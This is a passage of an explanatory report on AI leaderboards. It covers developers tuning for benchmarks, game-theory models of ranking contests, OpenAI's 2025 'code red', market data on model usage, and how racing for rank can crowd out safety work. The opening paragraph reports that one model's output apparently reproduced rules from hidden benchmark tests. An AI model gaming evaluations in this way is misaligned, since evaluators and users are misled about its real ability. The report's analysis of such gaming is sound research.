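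Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also included what seemed to be rules from hidden tests, which its instructions didn't contain. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, is to write a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, the list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but the task doesn't specify. When the model was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and a good model might guess some of the rules, but the increase between versions is suspicious.

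### Why tuning may never settle

Developers would save money if nobody tuned models for benchmarks. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) use game theory to ask whether developers could all stop.

In their game, each developer has a model with a fixed underlying quality. The developers know one another's quality, but the evaluator sees only scores. Each developer chooses how much to tune, then the evaluator ranks the models by score and each rank brings a set reward, which never increases further down the list. A developer's profit is

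profit = reward for its rank − cost of its tuning

Three assumptions describe how tuning affects scores. With equal tuning, the better model scores higher. Each further round of tuning raises the score by less. Matching a stronger model never gets easier for a weaker one as the target score rises.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt prove that in a stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium), the models must be ranked in order of quality. If a weaker model were ahead, the stronger model's developer could overtake it at no more than the cost the weaker model's developer was willing to accept to stay ahead.

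They then show that the only possible stable outcome has no tuning and the correct order. The developer in last place gets the last-place reward whatever it spends, so it spends nothing. The developer above it can then stay ahead without tuning, so it spends nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the list.

That outcome holds only if nobody wants to break it. For every model below first place, this condition must be true:

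cost of just overtaking the model above ≥ reward for the higher rank − reward for the current rank

If the condition fails anywhere on the list, no stable outcome exists.

For example, suppose developer A's model would score 80.0 without tuning and developer B's 79.0. First place is worth 100 and second place 60. Each extra point from tuning costs 10, the leaderboard shows scores to one decimal place, and A wins ties because its model is better.

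| Stage | A's score | A's tuning cost | B's score | B's tuning cost | Who wants to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 0 | 79.0 | 0 | B can spend 11 to gain 40 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 0 | 80.1 | 11 | A can spend 1 to gain 40 |
| 3 | 80.1 | 1 | 80.1 | 11 | B can spend 1 more to gain 40 |
| Later | 83.0 | 30 | 82.9 | 39 | B would save 39 by giving up |
| After B gives up | 83.0 | 30 | 79.0 | 0 | A can stop tuning and save 30 |

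Once A stops, the developers are back at stage 1. Their combined spending peaks at 69, and at that point A holds the same place it would have held if neither had tuned. Users gain nothing, so the spending cancels out.

The cycle in this example would stop if first place were worth only 70, because B would have to spend 11 to gain 10 and neither developer would tune. Flatter rewards therefore make the leaderboard more stable. The paper's discussion in places attributes the instability to flat or small reward gaps, but its theorem implies the opposite. A bigger difference in quality would also stop the cycle. If B's model scored 75.0 without tuning, B would have to spend 51 to gain 40. Tuning is most tempting when models are close together, as they were on SWE-bench Verified.

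The theorem covers only fixed amounts of tuning, so developers might still settle into choosing amounts at random, as bidders do in the all-pay auction. The result also depends on rewards that jump when two models swap places. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) instead assumes that a developer's reward is its average chance of beating its rivals, which rises smoothly as its model improves. In that game, a stable outcome exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough.

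Real rewards probably depend on both rank and the size of the lead. A developer can advertise first place however small its lead, while a buyer who tries several models may barely notice a one-point difference. Using data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Raman and colleagues also find that the top of the field is becoming more crowded, although developers keep different strengths. If buyers reward rank itself, crowding makes tuning more attractive because a smaller improvement is enough to overtake a rival.

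### Training every model before the test

Chen, Zhang and Hardt recommend tune-before-test, an existing idea in which the evaluator trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. Because tuning has diminishing returns, a developer that has already tuned its model gains little from the shared training, while an untuned rival catches up. Further private tuning then improves scores very little. In the example above, if shared training raised the spending needed for each extra point from 10 to 50 and left the gap at one point, B would have to spend 55 to gain 40 and wouldn't bother.

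The researchers tested the idea on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, using size as a proxy for quality. They trained each one on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted curves showing how its score improved. Without shared training, 18 extra steps would be enough to change a rank, compared with 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps.

The second number is a projection, because the researchers observed only 3,000 steps of training and extended the curves to about 128 times that length. It shows that overtaking becomes very hard, but the exact figure means little. Very little shared training may be needed. Using an approximate formula based on the same curves, the researchers estimate that if moving up one rank were worth 1,000 steps of training, about 4 shared steps would remove the temptation.

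All five models come from one family and differ greatly in size, while rivals at the top of a leaderboard are much closer. On HellaSwag, another benchmark in the study, no amount of training let the smaller models match the larger ones' scores, so there was already no temptation to train for the test. The game also leaves out noise in the scores, and including it would make the competition more like the Tullock lottery.

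Evaluators would also have to pay to train every model, and developers of closed models would have to allow it. Shared training could reward models that learn quickly over models that are already good. It also wouldn't fix contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers could keep its advantage after every model has trained on similar questions.

### How many tests a developer must train on

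Many leaderboards combine the results of dozens of tests, which should make them harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how much harder by treating a leaderboard as an election. The tests are voters, the models are candidates, and training on a test is like bribing a voter to rank your candidate first.

For each model, they found the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming training on a test produces a perfect score on it. They did this for MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives this number for the median model under four ways of combining the results.

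| How the leaderboard ranks models | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beats each rival on at least half the tests | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

Average scores are easy to manipulate because one huge gain can make up for many small deficits. If a model raises its score in one subject from 60% to 100% and moves from second place to first in that subject, its total rises by 40 points, but it has passed only one more rival. If models were ranked by the share of rivals they beat, a developer would therefore have to train on far more tests to manipulate the ranking. However, adding or removing other models can change the order under this method, which could matter on a leaderboard where developers submit several versions.

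The figures describe a typical model, and a strong one needs less help. Of the 22 models on MMLU, three (14%) could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when the leaderboard used average scores, but only one (5%) could when it used the share of rivals beaten. The assumption of perfect scores makes manipulation look easier than it is, since training on leaked data may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

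### Private tests and constant rebuilding

Benchmark makers have responded by keeping more of their questions or answers secret. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models with its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material in the index to 40%, saying this would make the index harder for developers to game. Version 5, released on October 27, raised the share to 60%. Its new private tests include FrontierCode 2.0, which assesses whether a project's maintainer would accept the AI's work. This addresses METR's complaint about SWE-bench Verified.

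Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index is a weighted average, so gains on a few public tests can still change the order. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is public, has 66 tasks and counts for 10% of the index. Solving about seven more of its tasks would add one point to a model's index score, which is the gap between first and second. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose output on Terminal-Bench 4.0 included apparent hidden rules, has the highest score on that benchmark.

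When version 5 of the index came out, the leader's advantage over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. (Artificial Analysis counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were still unreleased.) The widest gaps were on two public tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, so the growth can't be mainly due to private tests exposing tuning. The new version is harder, and Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so open-weight developers may have had less chance to tune for it or may just have weaker models.

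Keeping a test private prevents outside researchers from checking its questions for mistakes, and OpenAI's audits suggest that there may be many. A private test can still leak when an evaluator runs it on a developer's servers, because the developer may be able to see the questions, as it can on Arena.

Some researchers would rather keep producing new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates them automatically. Three leading models were much worse at guessing missing answer options in its questions than in existing benchmarks, which suggests that the models hadn't memorized the new questions. The disguised projects in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* similarly give an old task a new appearance for each test.

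Replacing tests takes a lot of work. Creating SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews, the 2026 audit took at least 830 more, and the human part of the SWE-Bench Pro audit added about 1,400. Artificial Analysis has released five updates to its index since January 2026, and its methodology page lists 14 retired tests, including older versions of current ones. Each major change makes scores harder to compare over time. For example, Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's August update with 63 points, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 58. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index to track models over time.

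In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than anyone has of how to build meaningful tests for the best models. Evaluators would need new tests even if nobody tuned models to the existing ones, because models keep improving. Artificial Analysis, for example, dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because scores had reached the top of its range. But when contamination or tuning spoils a test early, evaluators, who aren't competing for rank themselves, have to pay for a replacement sooner.

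## OpenAI's "code red" and the value of first place

How much a developer will spend to climb a leaderboard depends on what the higher rank is worth. Nobody publishes that figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from how developers react when they lose first place and what customers do when the rankings change.

### The December 2025 memo

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025. The model went to the top of Arena with 1,501 points and, as Invezz (2025) notes, was the first to pass 1,500. It also did well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. Google put it into Search and many of its other products on the same day.

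Two weeks later, on December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). He wanted staff to concentrate on improving the chatbot and delay other projects, which the Associated Press (2025) lists as advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

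At first sight, the delays meant that OpenAI was giving up revenue to get back to first place. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) explains that the company was counting on advertising and shopping for income as it tried to break even by 2030. The alert was to last eight weeks and end in late January with a major product update.

### Rank or users

Altman's memo suggests that he was worried about more than benchmark rank. He told staff that OpenAI would release a model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, but that ChatGPT still needed major improvements. So he declared the emergency even though he expected to close the benchmark gap within days. Quartz lists the improvements he wanted: better personalization, more speed, more reliability and answers to a wider range of questions. Personalization can't raise a model's score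 on Arena, where the models are anonymous and have no record of earlier chats with the visitor.

The promised model, GPT-5.2, came out in mid-December and put OpenAI back on top of many benchmarks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red hadn't directly determined its release date, though the extra resources had helped.

One item in the memo could also have raised OpenAI's rank. Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets as relying on users' feedback to boost engagement, at the risk of making the models more flattering. Arena's votes are a similar kind of feedback, so a model trained to please ChatGPT's users might also please Arena's voters.

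ChatGPT's traffic seems to have stalled rather than fallen, which weakens the main rival explanation for the code red, that OpenAI was losing users. Kahn and colleagues report that visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, but October has an extra day. If October's total was close to 6 billion, ChatGPT had about 194 million visits a day that month and 195 million in November. Visits to Gemini's website rose 14.3% to 1.35 billion over the same period, but ChatGPT was still much larger, with over 800 million users a week against Gemini's 650 million a month.

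Gemini was catching up quickly, though, growing from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. This growth came before Google released Gemini 3 in November, although Invezz attributes it to that model's success on Arena. A likelier cause is Google's image generator, Nano Banana, which went viral in August. Ajay Agrawal, who studies the economics of AI, told Kahn and colleagues that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into products they already used. Nine of those products have more than a billion users each.

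OpenAI was also under pressure in the business market, where the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. OpenAI disputes the figures and points out that Menlo invests in Anthropic.

OpenAI had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic", its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Earlier ones responded to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that the company had also declared a milder "code orange" over ChatGPT in October, a month before Gemini 3 came out. Some executives had already wanted this change of priorities. Low (2025) describes a group around Simo and the chief financial officer,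 Sarah Friar, that had been pushing for more resources for ChatGPT.

Google declared its own code red in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared. Arena didn't exist yet, so Google was reacting to a popular product, not a leaderboard.

Gemini 3's results probably influenced when Altman sent the memo, but most of what he asked for was meant to keep users. That work doesn't fit the definition of spending that cancels out, because if Google had matched every improvement, people would have had two faster and more reliable chatbots, even if the two companies' market shares had stayed the same.

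### First place in autumn 2026

First place on Arena changed hands quickly the following autumn. Most of the dates below come from *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Its scores sometimes differ by a point from those in IT之家's weekly digests.

| Date in 2026 | Model in first place | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,509 | 杨 |
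| October 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,525 | 杨 |
| October 29 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,528 | 杨 |
| Week to November 15 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 | IT之家 |
| November 22 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 or 1,528 | IT之家; 杨 |

Claude Opus 5.5 held first place for four days. Argon then passed it by 16 points, which means that visitors would prefer Argon to Claude about 52% of the time. Argon led for four weeks until Carbon, another Google model, replaced it, so Google kept first place. In the week to November 15, Carbon was 4 points ahead of Argon, and IT之家 treated the two as tied.

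Some launch scores later fell. Argon's dropped from 1,525 to 1,522 by mid-November and 1,520 a week later, while Opus 5.5's dropped from 1,509 to 1,506. Lucky early votes would produce this pattern, though changes this small could have other causes.

Much of the value of first place may come at launch, because a developer can keep advertising that its model "debuted at number one" after losing the position. Even four days in first place could therefore be valuable. This would also make a lucky launch score more valuable, along with the private testing that helps to produce one.

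Which model ranks first also depends on the index. Opus 5.5 led version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index for one day, until Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on October 28 with a score of 59. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon came first in only four of the index's nine tests. On a separate index for coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, Opus 5.5 led Carbon 62 to 59.

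Arena's own lists also rank the models differently. On its web development list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on November 22 with 1,824 points, and Carbon was fourth with 1,769. That 55-point gap means visitors would prefer Anthropic's model to Carbon about 58% of the time, and it is larger than any gap between neighbors at the top of the main list. On Arena's list for agents, Claude Fable 5.2 was again first, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh.

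A year after the code red, OpenAI had no model in the top ten of Arena's main list. Google held the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six. But GPT-6 Astra was only 2 points behind Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index, and a newer OpenAI model was fifth for web development. With this many lists, several developers can claim to lead at once, so each first place is probably worth less.

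### A contest over several abilities

A developer can also choose which abilities to compete on. Raman and colleagues model this choice as a contest in which each developer divides its investment among abilities such as mathematics, coding and writing. The leaderboard gives each ability a weight, and a developer's profit is

profit = weighted average chance of beating a rival − cost of total investment

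Developers can all end up making similar models if they are equally good at turning money into every ability, but they may specialize if they have different strengths. One example in the paper has two developers and two equally weighted abilities, which could be coding and writing. Developer A gets four times as much as B from investing in coding, and B gets four times as much as A from investing in writing. Returns diminish as investment grows, and each unit of investment costs 1/18.

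In equilibrium, A invests one unit in coding, B invests one unit in writing, and neither invests in anything else. A then wins two-thirds of the coding comparisons and one-third of the writing comparisons. Investing slightly more in coding would raise A's average win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost per unit. Investing in writing would raise it by only 1/36 per unit, so A doesn't. The same reasoning applies to B, with coding and writing swapped.

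Each developer wins half its comparisons overall, as it would if neither had invested, so the spending did not change their ranks. It was still useful, because users now have one model that is better at coding and another that is better at writing.

Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026 and found that developers kept some distinct strengths. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and weaker at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were better at following instructions and handling long prompts.

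Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. The researchers studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model. In each of eight categories, they compared how far the old model had trailed its best rival with how much the new one improved, after allowing for each developer's usual progress and for general trends. The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.117. If a model was 40 points behind in mathematics and 20 behind in coding, its successor would typically gain about 10 points more in mathematics than in coding.

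Luck could produce the same pattern. If an old model's score is unluckily low, the model will seem far behind its rivals, and its successor will seem to have improved a lot. Correcting for this barely changed the coefficient from 0.487. The team also randomly split about 116,000 votes in two and scored the same models on each half, so any "catching up" had to be noise. This gave a coefficient of about 0.10, far too small to explain the result, although these votes covered only four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories.

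Catching up doesn't prove that developers were chasing rank. Customers may have complained about the same weaknesses, and it's often easier to fix something a model does badly than to improve something it does well. Good methods may also have spread from one developer to another.

The models' scores have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. This is partly because leading developers released more models, but the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4 times.

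### Which models people use

In a winner-take-all market, even a narrow lead would bring most of the business. A former OpenAI researcher predicted this kind of outcome, telling Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI "in raw performance", it would kill OpenAI's business of selling model access to other companies.

Data from OpenRouter, which records how many tokens (pieces of text) customers send to and receive from each model, don't support such a drastic prediction. Raman and colleagues used an "effective number" of developers to measure how widely usage was spread. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as only 1.9. Usage spread out as the gaps at the top narrowed. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold and the effective number of models grew 2.4-fold.

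The same data show that ability matters. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader received 70% of all tokens. But that range is wide. The leader would win 70% of votes against a model 150 points behind, and in November 2026 the 30th-ranked model was only 45 points behind. Customers seem to want a model near the top, but not necessarily the one in first place.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to show that customers switched models quickly. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its usage, but none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point during the year.

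The most popular models often weren't the most capable, and for many purposes the best model wasn't worth the extra money. xAI took a large share from its rivals in late August with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast coding model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also became popular without being among the strongest models. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on the researchers' scale of ability, yet 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less.

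Different uses also had different leaders. Programmers chose models near the top of the scale, while translation users chose much weaker ones. Business within a single use could be very concentrated. Translation had a concentration index close to 8,000, about what a market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers would produce. It looks like a winner-take-all market in which the winner was not a top-ranked model, since translation had the lowest average ability of any use in the study.

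Token counts may also make the market look more evenly divided than it is. Open-source models received about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 but cost roughly 90% less than closed models of similar ability. If that price difference applied to all usage, they would have accounted for only about 3% of spending. The income that pays for developers' next models could therefore be much more concentrated than usage.

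### When a new model takes few customers from rivals

A model that overtakes its rivals on a leaderboard doesn't necessarily take their customers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew customers mostly from Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose usage fell sharply, while usage of the main rival models barely changed. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the comparable models lost much usage. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April, so new models could gain usage without taking it from rivals.

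Fradkin also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). This was partly because Google initially limited how much people could use its model. Customers may also have valued qualities the benchmark didn't measure, or found Claude better integrated with their coding tools.

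Fradkin noticed that popular apps used several models at once, which would make any single first place less important. But the later study by Demirer and colleagues, which replaced his, found that most firms using more than one model on Azure still sent over 90% of their usage to one. About half the firms on Azure used more than one model in mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier. They seem to have been trying out alternatives more than splitting their work between models. An app can show a more even mix because it combines the choices of many users. Azure's customers also had fewer models to choose from, because Azure offered neither Google's nor Anthropic's at the time.

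Both datasets cover only part of the market. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and programmers, and neither dataset includes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

### Separating rank from quality

None of these studies separates the effect of a higher rank from the effect of a better model. Prices often change at the same time. Google launched both Argon and Carbon at a 50% discount, and IT之家 lists them at half the price of Opus 5.5. If their usage then rose, the increase could come from quality, price, publicity or rank. Google also offered both models only to selected users at first, which would limit usage whatever their rank. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) notes this restriction for Argon, the earlier model.

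Popularity can also affect rank. A popular model gives its developer more data about what users want, which may help the next version rank higher. OpenRouter also chooses a model automatically for some requests, so not every token reflects a customer's decision. Raman and colleagues say their results don't show that leaderboards caused the convergence they found.

Close finishes would provide a better test. When two models are 4 points apart and their margins of error overlap, luck largely decides which one comes first. Across many such pairs, the narrow winners and narrow losers would be about equally good on average, so a lasting difference in their usage would show the effect of rank itself. Researchers would need pairs from different developers with similar prices and release dates, which may be hard to find.

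### Investors, recruits, buyers and bettors

A high rank could still help a company in ways that usage data miss, most plausibly by attracting investors. PPC Land repeats a report that Gemini 3's benchmark results sent the stock of Google's parent company, Alphabet, soaring. But investors learned about the model, its test results and its launch in Search at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the rank. Rank may matter more to a company that needs outside money. At the time of the code red, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, while Google could pay for its models out of existing profits. Economists have begun to study the connection between benchmarks and funding, for example in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026).

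The evidence on recruiting is only anecdotal, but it suggests that companies can attract strong researchers without a leading position on Arena. Goldman reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left by December 2025 for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Meta was still recovering from Llama 4, and Thinking Machines was new. A high rank might still have made recruiting cheaper for both.

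Companies that buy AI may use leaderboards to decide which models to try, even if they then choose between them on price and their own tests. If so, a developer would benefit from ranking near the top, but would not necessarily need to be first. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, seven of whom chose models mainly on the advice of people they knew. Leaderboards may still have influenced them indirectly, since that advice may itself have come from a leaderboard. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and those who knew the rankings distrusted them but still used them as a rough guide. The eight were students and postdoctoral researchers, so they can't represent companies spending millions of dollars.

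Rank matters most directly on prediction markets. Polymarket, for example, has let people bet on which company will lead Arena at the end of a month. A one-point lead can decide which bettors get paid, but the developer receives none of the winnings.

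## Why a contest for rank can reduce safety work

AI developers have limited staff, computing power and time before a launch. A developer that uses more of them to raise its rank may have less for safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. Economists described this kind of trade-off long before AI developers faced it.

### Helmets, teachers and unmeasured work

Frank argued that people settle for too little safety at work, and take too little vacation, because others can't easily compare either one. Suppose a worker takes a riskier job for higher pay and uses the money to move near a better school. If other parents do the same, they bid up house prices, and all of them face more danger even though no more children get into good schools than before. Frank saw this as a reason for workplace safety rules even where workers understand the risks.

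The economist Thomas Schelling gave a simpler example in 1973. Most professional hockey players played without helmets even though they knew the danger. One told *Newsweek* that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league required it. A player without a helmet may see and hear slightly better, but if nobody wears one, nobody gains an advantage and everyone risks a head injury. The National Hockey League began requiring new players to wear helmets in 1979.

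Safety is harder to enforce in AI than in hockey, because a referee can see whether a player is wearing a helmet, but outsiders can't easily see how carefully a developer tested its model. A player who skips the helmet also suffers most of the harm himself, while an unsafe model can hurt people outside the contest.

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why strong rewards for measured work can reduce unmeasured work. If schools pay teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary, or to give the unmeasured work to different people. Nobody sets the reward for a high leaderboard rank, so nobody can simply lower it, but a developer can give its safety team a separate budget.

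The argument assumes that measured and unmeasured work compete for the same time. If doing one well makes the other easier, rewarding the measured work can increase both.

### A contest with a safety budget

Suppose two developers each have 100 to spend. Each spends x on raising its score and the remaining 100 − x on safety. They compete for a prize of 120, and each expects a share of it equal to its share of total score spending, as in Tullock's contest. Safety also benefits the developer itself, for example by preventing costly failures, but each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the rival spends y on its score, then

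payoff = 120 · x/(x + y) + 10 · ln(100 − x)

Moving one more unit from safety to score adds 120y/(x + y)² to the expected prize and loses 10/(100 − x) of the benefit from safety. The developer keeps moving money until the two are equal. Because the developers are alike, y equals x, so

30/x = 10/(100 − x), and therefore x = 75

Each developer spends 75 on its score and 25 on safety. If the prize doubles to 240, the 30 becomes 60 and safety spending falls to about 14. The next table shows what happens if the prize stays at 120 and the developers limit their score spending to 50.

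| Who accepts the limit | A's safety spending | B's safety spending | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Only A | 50 | 25.7 | 87.4 | 104.2 |

A joint limit doubles safety spending, leaves the odds even and makes both developers better off. But if A holds back alone, it loses about 5, while B barely changes its spending and gains 12.

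The example's biggest omission is the public value of better models. It treats score spending as useless except for winning, so the developers would do best to agree to spend almost nothing on it. The joint limit moves 50 in total from score to safety and leaves the developers about 14 better off together. If each unit of score work were worth at least 0.28 more to the public than a unit of safety work, the limit would do more harm than good. The limit would probably help if the developers were spending the money on benchmark-specific tuning, but it might not if they were making models better at medicine.

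The assumption of a fixed budget is also unrealistic, because developers can raise more money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that competition of this kind leads firms to invest more than the benefit to society justifies. Extra money could protect a safety budget, but it can't quickly produce experienced researchers or add weeks before a launch.

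### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of AI safety under competition, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. That race ends in a single, decisive victory, which is very different from a month at the top of Arena. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking fewer precautions helps a team win. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

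A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, and that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n equally cautious teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The two balance when

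s = µ/(en), or complete safety if this exceeds 1

Safety therefore falls with more enmity or more teams. It rises when µ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

### Why the number of rivals matters

In the worked example, as in Tullock's original contest, each developer spends less on its score when it has more rivals, because an extra unit of spending brings a smaller return. The benefit of safety stays the same, so each developer spends more on safety.

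In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the gain from cutting safety doesn't shrink as teams join. The expected cost does, because a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. The worked example behaves the same way if a developer benefits from its own safety only when it wins:

payoff = chance of winning · (120 + 10 · ln(100 − x))

| Number of developers | Each one's safety spending if safety always benefits it | Each one's safety spending if only the winner benefits |
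|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12 |
| 5 | 34 | 8 |
| 10 | 48 | 7 |

The middle column seems more realistic for leaderboards, because a developer in fifth place still sells its model and a serious accident would damage its business. But ten fairly careful developers could together cause more accidents than two careless ones.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Armstrong's. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. With more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that stayed out would still suffer from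 a disaster its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources makes a disaster less likely below the same number and more likely above it. A firm that convincingly commits to moving cautiously should also lead its rivals to slow down, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, where two of the three researchers work. In the worked example above, B hardly responds to A's restraint, so this effect also depends on the model.

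### The contest and the shared risk

Competing developers have two reasons to go too fast. Each wants to win, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons in a model where laboratories compete for commercial leadership and each chooses how much of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable.

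In the main scenario, three laboratories each use 50% of their computing power for this research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If all three followed a rule chosen to maximize their joint profits, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

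The difference arises because a racing laboratory needs a larger reduction in risk to justify waiting. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard, a cumulative measure of risk, by at least 0.25%. For a racing laboratory, the reduction must be at least 8.3%. Of this, 0.25% covers the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.5% arises because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5% comes from the contest.

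If the contest disappeared but each laboratory still counted only its own share of the hazard, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the laboratories still competed but each counted all the hazard it added, the chance would fall to 33%. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removing the causes. That share is 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

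These figures are less informative than they look. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend 50% on research and then chose a contest strong enough to produce that number, so the contest's large role in the results comes partly from that assumption. The model also omits benefits to consumers, which helps explain why its common rule cuts research to 0.06% of computing power.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% with no limit on speed, each would increase its capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for audits and safety controls but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race in place.

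The share of computing power each laboratory uses for research also rises with the number of laboratories, from 11% with two to 95% with four. But Gan assumes that an extra laboratory doesn't raise the industry's total hazard if all keep the same pace. If each laboratory adds its own hazard instead, individual research shares can fall as more join, although total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

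### When rivals know each other's capabilities

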